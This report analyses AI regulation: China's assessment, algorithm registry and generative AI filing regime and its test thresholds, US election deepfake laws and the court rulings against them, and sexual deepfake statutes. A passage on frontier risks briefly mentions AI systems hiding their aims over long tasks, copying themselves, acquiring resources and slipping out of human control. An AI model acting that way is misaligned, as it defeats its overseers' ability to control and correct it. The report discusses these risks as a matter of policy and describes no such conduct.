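The idea predated the 2018 rule. The Ministry of Public Security's *Information security technology. Basic procedures and requirements for internet service security evaluation* (2015) set out how companies and police should assess internet services. DigiChina's *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017) translates a stricter rule that followed for online news. A news service that adopted a new technology had to assess itself and then ask the regulator for an official assessment,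 which could take 45 working days. If that assessment found risks without adequate safeguards, the service could not use the technology until it had fixed them. The 2018 rule extended nearly the same test from news to most places where people talk online, but replaced the official assessment with a review of the company's own report.

### Article 10 of the 2019 rules

Article 10 of the 2019 text brought deep learning into this system. Under it, the Cyberspace Administration of China requires an assessment when a provider uses deep learning, virtual reality or similar new technology to launch an audio or video service with "media properties or social mobilisation functions", or to add such functions to an existing service. The article leaves the procedure to "relevant state provisions", most obviously the 2018 rule.

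Article 10 may not have added much. The 2018 rule already named short videos and treated new technology as a reason for an assessment, so a video platform that introduced face-swapping would probably have needed one anyway. The article may have mattered more for an app like Zao, whose main purpose was making clips, because the services named in 2018 are mostly for publishing and discussion. It also made clear to companies that officials regarded deep learning as a risk worth reporting.

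### The algorithm registry

The Cyberspace Administration of China added a register in its December 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. A provider whose service can sway or mobilise the public must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing gives the provider's name, the form of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Officials have 30 working days to accept the filing, and may reject it only if documents are missing, in which case they must say why. A provider that refuses to file risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The duty to carry out a security assessment is in a separate article.

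On paper, the registry only keeps records. Sheehan describes the first public entries, from August 2022, as short and non-technical. They ranged from search filters to apps that recommend parenting tips. But the regulator's user manual shows that companies also had to disclose privately which datasets they had trained on and whether the data included biometric or identity information. Sheehan thinks the self-assessment report probably follows the 2018 assessment rule. Officials may have struggled to use this material at first. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* account of a meeting at which ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms to the regulator in metaphors.

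The deep synthesis provisions of 2022 extended the registry to suppliers, which had almost no duties under the 2019 rules. Under article 19, the Cyberspace Administration of China requires filings both from companies that offer a generating service and from companies that provide the technology behind it. Article 15 also requires suppliers and service providers to carry out security assessments of models, templates and similar tools that can generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, or that can depict objects or scenes touching on national security or the national image.

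Two other articles help enforce these duties. App stores must check that a deep synthesis app has completed its assessment and filing, and can refuse to list it if it hasn't. Officials who find a serious information security risk can order a company to suspend updates or stop registering new users.

### Did the registry come from deepfake policy?

There is a good case that China's algorithm registry did not originate in the deepfake rules, because it has precedents unrelated to synthetic faces. China has long made people register things with the government, and Sheehan's examples include construction projects, published books and the colour of each car. Officials later registered non-commercial websites in the same way, and in 2019 the internet regulator began to register blockchains. The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found came in 2016, after a student died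 following bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had manipulated its results. Another possible model is New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which an expert mentioned to the Chinese regulator during consultations on the recommendation rules.

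The wording of the rules supports this account. The 2018 general assessment rule uses the phrase "public opinion properties", whereas article 10 of the 2019 deepfake rules uses "media properties". The recommendation rules of 2021 and the deep synthesis provisions of 2022 both use the 2018 phrase, so their drafters seem to have copied the 2018 rule rather than the 2019 rules. Article 10 also borrows "new technologies and new applications" from the title of the 2017 rule on news services. As far as the texts show, the assessment system influenced the deepfake rules more than the deepfake rules influenced the assessment system.

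Recommendation policy and deepfake policy always overlapped. The same technical committee studied both in 2019, and the party leadership listed them together in 2020. Article 9 of the recommendation rules repeats the 2019 duty to hold back unlabelled synthetic material. Article 2 names generative algorithms first among five types, ahead of personalised feeds and rankings. The registry therefore covered generators from March 2022, ten months before the deep synthesis provisions took effect.

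The security assessment and the registry either predate deepfake policy or originated outside it, but Chinese regulators used their rules on synthetic media to extend both tools from the public-facing service to the company and model behind it. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, compares reusable tools of this kind to scaffolding that makes each successive regulation easier to build.

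### How a generative AI service files today

The July 2023 interim measures on generative AI kept the existing security assessment and algorithm filing duties for services that can sway or mobilise the public. Regulators also developed a pre-launch filing for the generative AI service as a whole. A company that has trained a chatbot and wants to open it to the public in China goes through roughly the following steps.

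The company first tests itself. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has set the tests since 1 November 2025. The company builds a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions likely to draw out bad answers. It writes another 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It then samples its training data and the model's output.

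| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each medium | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
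| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether. It uses questions that a general chatbot should answer, including at least 20 each on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". In a bank of 500 questions, a model could refuse all 20 on Chinese history and stay within the 5% limit on refusals, but refusing 20 on each of the four topics would raise its refusal rate to 16%.

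The company then applies through the internet regulator's local office. It submits the application form with the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for workers who annotate training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that local officials were also testing companies' models with batches of questions, many of them about political subjects and Xi Jinping, and reviewing training data.

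If officials are satisfied, the national regulator completes the filing and publishes it. The service must then display the model's name and filing number. If officials are not satisfied, the company must revise the model or its safeguards and try again before it can launch the service. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months.

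A company has a shorter route if it builds an app on somebody else's filed model, for example by sending users' questions to that model over the internet. It registers with the local office and does not need a national filing.

### What changed from the 2023 draft

The 2025 standard has the same pass marks as the first public version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), although the models being tested have changed greatly since then. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Sheehan summarised the 2023 draft as allowing less than 4% objectionable training data and requiring over 90% acceptable answers to sensitive prompts.

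Much of the standard's wording around the numbers is softer than the draft's. The draft said that providers' generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", which no language model could achieve. The standard calls for technical measures to reduce errors. The draft also required a company to file again after an important update, while the standard's section on updates calls only for a new in-house assessment. The detailed test methods are now in an appendix "for reference", though the 90% threshold for answers is still in the main text.

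TC260's draft would also have banned companies from building on any foundation model (a large general model that other products use as their base) that its maker had not filed. The standard's chapters on models and safety measures contain no such ban. The shorter registration route still gives app makers an incentive to choose a filed model, which partly serves the draft's aim.

Other requirements are new. Companies must look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and must separate the training environment from the one that serves users, physically or through software. A model that runs on a phone needs its own keyword filter that updates whenever the phone is online. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete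 fiercely and release models quickly.

### Is filing a licence?

Sheehan argued in 2024 that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. Under the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, a ministry cannot create a licence through its own rules, which may explain why the regulator calls the procedure a filing. The law also requires an authority that refuses a licence to give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. If officials leave a filing open, the company may have no decision to challenge.

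Later evidence mostly supports him. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average time for a filing to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The 2021 rules allow 30 working days, about six weeks, to check that documents are complete. That filings still take two months, even with this guidance, suggests that officials are still judging the product. Apple's AI service also completed a filing in November 2026 to extend it to tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If the registry only kept records, Apple probably would not have had to wait for acceptance before adding devices.

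The regulator accepts many services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered apps or functions at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026, these totals had risen to 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). New filings averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026.

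These numbers show that filing is not a near-total barrier, but they are also consistent with a licensing system that approves many applications. They leave out companies that gave up, were still waiting or never applied, so nobody outside the government can calculate a pass rate. "Close to licensing" is a fair description of the rules for services open to the Chinese public, but not of those for models in general, because the 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

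### Human-like services

The 2026 rules on AI companions and other human-like services use security assessments and filings too. In the December 2025 draft, the regulator proposed that providers submit a security assessment at launch, after a major technical change, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It also proposed an algorithm filing under the 2021 recommendation rules.

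The draft followed the structure of the 2018 rule, which required a new assessment when a service's user base was "markedly increasing", but replaced that phrase with figures. The subject of the assessment was different, though. A conversation with an AI companion is private and seems unlikely to start a protest. The assessment in the draft covered how well a provider could recognise users in serious danger and bring in a human, as well as how many people used the service, for how long and at what ages. Regulators had applied a procedure designed for crowds to the mental health of individuals, which is a clear case of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

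Only one of the 133 services newly filed in September and October 2026 was human-like. Companies may have filed other companion products earlier as ordinary chatbots, or may run them on another company's model and need only local registration.

### Content risks and frontier risks

The standard lists 31 risks that an answer may contain. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, separatism or terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including the unauthorised use of somebody's likeness. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The list omits hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system.

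Instructions for growing a pathogen could still count as a failure, either under "endangering national security" or under the general item for content that other laws prohibit. But the standard does not require any questions about pathogens, and the pass mark is an average. A category with the minimum of 20 questions makes up 1% of a bank of 2,000, so a model could fail every question in it and still score 99%. An average is a reasonable measure for insults or errors, because each bad answer does limited harm, but one complete and correct answer about weapons may be enough to cause serious harm.

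The standard has a different gap on cyber risk. Its checks for backdoors, injection attacks and flaws in open-source code protect the model and its users from attackers, but they do not measure whether the model could itself break into other people's systems. To measure that, an evaluator would have to give the model a realistic target and the tools to attack it, then see how far it got. A question bank is even less suited to testing for loss of control, which depends on what a system does over a long task, perhaps while hiding its aims. A single answer reveals little about that.

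Officials first see a model when its maker files to open it to the public. By then the company has trained it and may have been using it internally for months, including to write code or do research. The filing procedure does not cover risks that arise during that period.

Chinese standards officials know about these dangers. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, seven months before the government issued the final standard. The framework warns that AI could help people without expertise to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and could automate cyberattacks. It adds that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. But the framework is guidance, and no company has to pass a test under it. The final standard kept the five groups and 31 risks of the 2023 draft almost word for word. This looks like path dependence,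 although the committee may also have judged that nobody yet had a reliable test for the other risks.

The framework's second version, from September 2025, added dependence on human-like AI to the list of risks, and within ten months the regulator had binding rules on it in force. The regulator has issued nothing comparable on loss of control. Dependence was easier to fit into the existing system because it arises in a consumer service that the regulator already supervised and because companies can count users and hours of use.

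Official language became much stronger in November 2026. China's economic planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and faster legislation, ifeng reported. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, said frontier models were showing the first signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might put humanity's survival at risk. Neither the promise nor the essay creates a duty for any company. Life-cycle standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing does not, but only if the drafters include dangerous capabilities.

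Who drafts the rules also matters. Sheehan suggested in 2023 that the internet regulator's leading role might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and he expected the Ministry of Science and Technology to gain influence over rules on the underlying research. A ministry that had never run the filing system would have less reason to base its rules on that system's 31 risks.

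## American election deepfake laws and the court rulings against them

American states had no equivalent of China's internet regulator when they began to write rules on election deepfakes. Legislators left enforcement to candidates or prosecutors, and judges then had to decide whether the First Amendment allowed the laws. Texas and California passed the first ones in 2019, and 28 states had them by January 2026. Federal judges have ruled against at least three of these laws, two in California and one in Montana.

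### A Texas crime and a California civil rule

The Texas law, SB 751, makes it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, if the maker intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. It defines a deep fake video as one made with intent to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something they did not do. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine, according to a 2019 description of the law by the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting. The definition does not cover a cloned voice in a phone call. The law has no exemption for satire or labelled videos, though a label would presumably make intent to deceive harder to prove.

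Texas legislators put this offence in a section of the election code about the true source of political messages. An older offence there applies to anyone who knowingly misrepresents who sent a campaign communication, "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", and the 2019 legislators reused that phrase. They treated a deepfake much like a leaflet with a false sender, which may be why the offence contains so little about technology.

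California's AB 730 is a civil rule for the last 60 days before an election. It applies to anyone who distributes "materially deceptive" images, video or sound recordings of a candidate. Media meets this definition if a reasonable person would both mistake it for authentic and get a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from it than from the original. Brightening a video would not meet the second condition.

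The distributor must also act with actual malice and intend either to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive someone into voting for or against the candidate. Actual malice, a term from American libel law, means knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

Under AB 730, only the candidate shown in the media can sue, and must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. A distributor can avoid liability by including a notice such as "This video has been manipulated". In a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. In a sound recording, it must be read aloud at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than that. The law exempts satire and parody, broadcasters paid to carry an advertisement, and news outlets that tell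 their audience the media's authenticity is in question.

Several of these features came from the 1998 act on superimposed photographs, which already required actual malice. Its disclaimer read "This picture is not an accurate representation of fact" and had to be in the largest type used in the material. But the 1998 act let any registered voter ask a court to block the picture, a right that AB 730 limited to the candidate. The 1998 act was due to take effect again when AB 730 expired, but a 2022 act postponed that to 1 January 2027.

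### The dispute of 2019

Californians argued about the constitutional problem before AB 730 passed. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in support of an earlier version. He argued that free speech protects a marketplace of ideas, and that a video of a candidate saying things they never said "offers nothing useful to public discourse". He pointed out that the law already punishes perjury and false advertising, and that a public figure can win a libel case by proving actual malice. AB 730 used the same standard.

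The California News Publishers Association replied that AB 730 was not narrowly tailored. The association relied on the 2016 appeals decision against Ohio's law on false campaign statements, in which the judges objected that a complaint might not be settled before the vote. AB 730 gave election suits priority on the court calendar but set no deadline. The publishers argued that damages awarded to a candidate after an election do not make that election fairer.

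A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union of California had more practical objections. It predicted that voters would wrongly trust any video without a notice, a concern that researchers have since tested in experiments. It warned that a candidate could sue over a genuine recording, knowing no court would rule before election day, and use the pending case to call the recording fake. It also said that federal law would stop the bill from applying to social media, where voters were most likely to see deepfakes.

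### From two states to 28

Almost no other state followed for more than three years. Then generative tools became cheap and the 2024 presidential election approached. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan passed laws in 2023, and most of the other states did so in the next two years.

Some later drafters clearly worked from the first two laws, California's AB 730 and the Texas act. Washington's 2023 act repeats AB 730's phrase about a "fundamentally different understanding or impression", and its notice uses the California wording. Minnesota's drafters seem to have started from the Texas act. The Minnesota law, reproduced in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), requires an "intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", exactly as in Texas. It also covers anyone who "enters into a contract or other agreement" to spread a deepfake,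 words that appear in the older part of the Texas section. Florida's 2024 act combined the two models. It describes the content it covers much as Texas did, as a real person performing an action that did not occur, but requires a disclaimer instead of banning it. The shared wording shows that these laws descend from the first two, but drafters may have taken the phrases from a third state or an advocacy group's model bill rather than directly from California or Texas.

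Later laws were mostly broader. Legislators extended the Texas approach to still images and sound, and often lengthened the period before the vote when the restrictions applied. Minnesota set this period at 90 days in 2023, and in 2024 added the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the whole period of absentee voting. Under the 2024 amendment, a state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office. Some legislators lowered the mental standard too. Minnesota's 2023 text covered people who "reasonably should know" that an item is a deepfake, and Montana's 2025 law covers those who "should have known". People can therefore break these laws through carelessness, without the recklessness that Chemerinsky assumed in his comparison to libel.

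California went furthest, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 17 September 2024. AB 2839 covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines as well as candidates, and generally applied for 120 days before an election. AB 2655 put duties on large online platforms.

There seem to be no reported convictions under SB 751 or damages awards under AB 730. The laws may have deterred people, but it is equally possible that deceptive election deepfakes were rare, or that candidates didn't think a lawsuit was worth the trouble in the last weeks of a campaign. Officials dealt with the best-known American case under other laws. In January 2024, a recorded call imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, $6 million for breaking caller ID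 rules. In 2025, a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

### Strict scrutiny and the satire label

American judges apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject. The state must show that the law protects a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that falsehood alone does not remove First Amendment protection. A state can more easily punish defamation and fraud, but those categories are narrow and usually require proof of actual harm.

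The main test case arose from a parody video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without the label, and Newsom publicly condemned it. Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed the two bills, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

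John Mendez, a federal trial judge in California's Eastern District, provisionally blocked AB 2839 that October and issued his final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), on 29 August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes can deceive voters and that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. But he found that the law failed the second half of the test for several reasons.

The law punished fakes that were likely to harm a candidate but left flattering ones alone, so it discriminated by viewpoint. Someone could legally fake a video of a candidate comforting flood victims, for instance, but not one of the same candidate insulting them. The law also treated speakers differently. Candidates could post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, but an ordinary person could not post the same fake even with a disclaimer, unless it was satire.

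California compared AB 2839 to defamation law. Mendez replied that defamation requires actual injury and lets only the injured person sue, whereas AB 2839 let any recipient of deceptive content sue, even over a repost. AB 730 had been much closer to Chemerinsky's defamation comparison, since only the depicted candidate could sue. By letting recipients sue, legislators moved back towards the 1998 act, which had let any registered voter seek an injunction.

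The law was also vague. Mendez imagined a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's supporters and offend everyone else, so nobody could predict whether it would harm the candidate's "electoral prospects". At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

Legislators had dropped AB 730's exemption for satire and instead required satirists to state that they had manipulated the material. Mendez held that this compelled them to speak, and that the required notice was so large it would fill the screen on many videos. A compulsory disclaimer, he wrote, "would kill the joke". The size rule came from AB 730, which had adapted it from a 1998 rule for captions on campaign photographs. Large type beside a picture on a leaflet leaves the picture visible, but on a phone screen it may cover the video.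 Copying the rule therefore weakened the law in court, although Mendez would probably have rejected the label even in smaller type. When California suggested removing the size rule, he answered that the law would then single out humour for labelling while leaving more harmful fakes unlabelled.

California also asked Mendez to apply the less demanding test that judges use for campaign finance disclosures. He refused, reasoning that strict scrutiny still applies when a law compels people to disclose facts outside commercial speech. Companies have since made similar compelled-speech arguments against disclosure requirements for AI developers.

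His order protects only Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and one other plaintiff from enforcement of AB 2839, though his reasoning would help anyone else the state sued under the law.

### Platforms and Section 230

With AB 2655, California tried to regulate online platforms, where AB 730 could not apply. The law required platforms with at least a million users in the state to give users a way to report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label content that met the law's definition. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* gives the removal deadline as 72 hours. Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's decision could go to court.

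Mendez struck down the law on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported. He held that Section 230 overrode the law and said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". He did not need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. The civil liberties coalition had therefore been right about social media in 2019.

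California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), X Corp.'s response, describes the state's arguments. Section 230 forbids treating platforms as publishers, and the state argues that AB 2655 does not do so because publishers exercise discretion, while the law requires platforms to remove or label whatever meets its definition. The state also argues that platforms need only respond to reports rather than search for deepfakes, and that any penalty would be for disobeying a statute rather than for an editorial choice.

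X Corp. answers that Section 230 prevents exactly this kind of law, which replaces a platform's decisions about posts with the state's. It also argues that platforms would still have to search, because the law requires them to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove copies of a known deepfake. Platforms would also have to judge many cases. The district court counted at least 866 candidates covered in the 2026 elections, and perhaps several hundred thousand elected officials across the country.

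X Corp.'s argument is stronger. If Section 230 did not apply when a law removes a company's discretion, a state could avoid it by making any removal duty mandatory. The state's point about user reports is more reasonable as policy, because answering complaints is a lighter duty than monitoring everything. But judges have generally applied the immunity even to platforms that knew about a harmful post. Congress has more freedom than a state because it can limit its own statute, and in 2025 it required platforms to remove intimate images after a complaint.

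The state filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026, and the challengers answered on 11 March. Cahill (2026), the law firm for X Corp., reported eleven outside briefs supporting its client. In August 2026 the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute still listed no decision. A reversal on Section 230 might not save the law, because the challengers also rely on the First Amendment.

### Minnesota: no ruling on the constitution yet

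Kohls also challenged the Minnesota law, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. The Eighth Circuit ruled against both in February 2026 without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

Minnesota's definition covers only material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. The judges reasoned that nobody could reasonably mistake a video labelled as parody for a factual record, so Kohls faced no real threat of prosecution and could not sue. The law does not mention labels, but this test in effect exempts labelled parody and lets satirists choose how to signal the joke, with no required wording or type size. This is a better design than California's compulsory notice, although it protects a video's creator more than people who share the video after the label is gone.

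Franson had shared the video without a label, so she did have standing. There was evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting senator had thought the video realistic. But she had voted for the law and then waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction against it, and the judges held that the delay justified refusing one.

The state submitted two expert statements that free speech alone could not counter deepfakes. The trial judge excluded one, by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception, because it cited articles that ChatGPT had invented. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the appeals court later refused a rehearing, and the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a suit by X Corp.

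That second suit has not settled the main question either. In December 2025 the judge dismissed X Corp.'s claim that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law. FindLaw explains that the company lacked standing to bring the claim before the law was enforced, so the decision does not contradict the California ruling. The First Amendment claim remains on hold.

### Montana's pride-flag mailers

Montana's law, passed in 2025, restricts election communications containing deepfakes for 60 days before voting and exempts satire, as AB 730 did. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the Montana law as requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content.

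The case arose from printed leaflets sent to voters by Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel. The leaflets used AI-made pictures of state legislators holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes another picture, which showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump as a comment on support for a fuel tax. Several of the people targeted filed complaints.

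Bartel and the committee sued in May 2026. On 20 August, the day before the injunction hearing, the state's commissioner of political practices dismissed the complaints because the leaflets were "humorous or outlandish" enough to be satire. Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute suspected that the state wanted to avoid a ruling (*Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*). The satire exemption protected the committee only after months of dispute, when the primary election was already over.

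Judge Susan Watters issued a preliminary injunction against Montana's election deepfake law on 16 September. Ibrahim (2026), in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, reports that she considered the First Amendment challenge likely to succeed and focused on the law's reference to an "intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, gives viewpoint discrimination as the ground for the ruling. Like California's law, Montana's targeted fakes that attack a candidate.

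*Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order protects only Bartel and the committee. Watters thought their fear of enforcement was justified after the complaints in the primary. The order is preliminary, so Montana can still defend the law at trial.

The ruling matters for AB 730, California's 2019 law, because the two clauses are so similar. One legislator complained that Bartel's leaflet was meant to injure the candidate's reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter", and AB 730 lists nearly the same two alternatives. Its second alternative includes deceiving people into voting *for* a candidate, so it covers some flattering fakes. But its first has the same one-sidedness that troubled Watters, and a judge could well object to it for that reason.

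### The states' best replies

California argued that AB 2839 covered only media falsely presented as an authentic record. A forged recording differs from an opinion or an exaggeration because viewers treat a recording as evidence and have no obvious way to check it. This distinction is also the most persuasive part of Chemerinsky's argument. But good parody can look authentic too, and the state had conceded that a voter might think the Harris video was real.

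The states also say that correction comes too late. California's expert called political deepfakes "sticky" and said they spread too fast for the government to counter. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, and to the chatbot Grok. Mendez found that California had not shown such alternatives to be unworkable. He applied the burden of proof correctly, but his evidence was weak. Growing use of a correction tool does not show that it reaches voters in the last two days of a campaign. A lawsuit is usually even slower, though. Kohls posted his video in July 2024, and the final ruling on AB 2839 came more than a year later.

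A third reply was that a judge should not strike down a whole law if most of its applications are valid. The Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that judges must compare a law's constitutional and unconstitutional applications. Mendez answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it. A legislature could meet this objection by covering flattering fakes too, but the law would then restrict more speech and would still restrict it based on its content.

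### Which features failed

| Law | Period before the vote | Satire and labels | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 751 (2019) | 30 days | Neither exempt | No reported ruling on the deepfake offence |
| California AB 730 (2019) | 60 days | Both exempt | No reported ruling |
| Minnesota (2023) | 90 days, later extended | Labelled parody falls outside the definition | Injunction refused; constitutionality undecided |
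| California AB 2839 (2024) | 120 days in general | Satire must carry a label | Unconstitutional; order covers the plaintiffs |
| Montana (2025) | 60 days | Satire exempt; disclaimer on other AI-made attacks | Probably unconstitutional; order covers the plaintiffs |

The 2019 laws may have lasted partly because nobody had a strong reason to challenge them. AB 730 exempts satirists, who brought the California case, and does not regulate platforms. But a defendant charged with the Texas deepfake offence would probably begin with *Ex parte Stafford*, in which a Texas appeals court held in 2023 that the older offence of misrepresenting a message's source was unconstitutional. The decision did not concern deepfakes, but the deepfake offence is in the same section and uses the same words about intent.

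Judges have objected less to regulating election deepfakes than to features that legislators added or kept: rules triggered by harm to a candidate, lawsuits by people who suffered no injury, compulsory labels on jokes, and duties for platforms. The pre-election period in which the laws applied played little part in the rulings. Mendez named some narrower options. A state could punish false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters or stops them from voting. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates injured by unprotected false speech. A law against false statements about voting procedures would cover the Biden call if the call gave the wrong date, but perhaps not if it only urged people to stay at home.

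Of the labelling rules, those for campaigns probably have the best chance of surviving in court. California's third 2024 law, AB 2355, requires political committees to say when they have used AI to generate or substantially alter an advertisement. It does not apply to ordinary people who share a video, and committees already have to say who paid for their advertisements. The state could therefore argue more credibly for the less strict test used in campaign finance cases. That argument could still fail, because Mendez used broad terms when he rejected the comparison with campaign finance disclosure for satirists. AB 2355 also does not cover anonymous deepfakes from outside a campaign, the main danger that legislators in Texas and California described in 2019.

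## Laws on sexual deepfakes, from the sharer to the platform and the toolmaker

Laws against sexual deepfakes have had less trouble in court than the election laws. The earliest apply to the person who shares an image. Newer ones also apply to the website that shows it and, since 2025, to the company whose software made it.

### Virginia, California and New York

In 2014, Virginia made it a crime to spread nude images of another person without authority and with intent to "coerce, harass, or intimidate". A one-sentence amendment in 2019, the first state law on sexual deepfakes, extended that crime to fabricated images. Its drafters seem to have borrowed most of the wording from federal law on child sexual abuse images. Since 1996, that law has covered altered pictures of a real child whose image somebody used in "creating, adapting, or modifying" the picture, if the child is recognisable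 by "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic". The Virginia amendment contains both phrases.

The Virginia crime is narrow because prosecutors must prove malice as well as intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. Someone who made deepfakes of an actress for other fans could argue that he admired her and never meant her to see them.

California's AB 602 dropped that requirement and let the victim sue. According to the law firm commentary *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn* (DWT, 2019), someone who makes and discloses the material is liable if they should have known that the person shown did not consent. Someone who merely passes it on is liable only if they actually knew. A disclaimer is a defence under AB 730 but not under AB 602. It may correct a voter's mistake, but it does little to help a woman whose colleagues have seen the picture.

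New York's 2020 act follows AB 602 closely. Both protect a person who appears, "as a result of digitization", to give a performance they never gave. "Performance" is an odd word for what happens to most victims, and probably reflects the influence of the actors' union, which supported both laws. New York's knowledge requirement is slightly easier to meet than California's, since someone who only shares the material can be liable if they should have known there was no consent.

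| | Virginia HB 2678 (2019) | California AB 602 (2019) | New York S5959-D (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Anyone who spreads or sells the image | A maker who discloses it; anyone else who discloses it | Anyone who discloses or publishes it |
| State of mind | Malice, and intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Maker should have known there was no consent; others must know | Should have known there was no consent |
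| Who brings the case | Prosecutor | Person depicted | Person depicted |
| Consequence | Up to 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine | Damages and the defendant's profits; up to $150,000 in statutory damages if malicious | Damages, including punitive damages, and court orders |

All three laws applied to the person who made or shared the image, and none regulated the software or its maker. That was reasonable in 2019, because hobbyists had built FakeApp and a legislature had no obvious company to regulate. Virginia's exemption for internet providers was already in the 2014 law, and the 2019 act only moved it into its own paragraph.

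### The Take It Down Act

A victim who wins damages from the person who posted a picture may still find it online. Congress addressed this with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act's criminal part forbids knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Its rules for platforms took effect a year after the signing.

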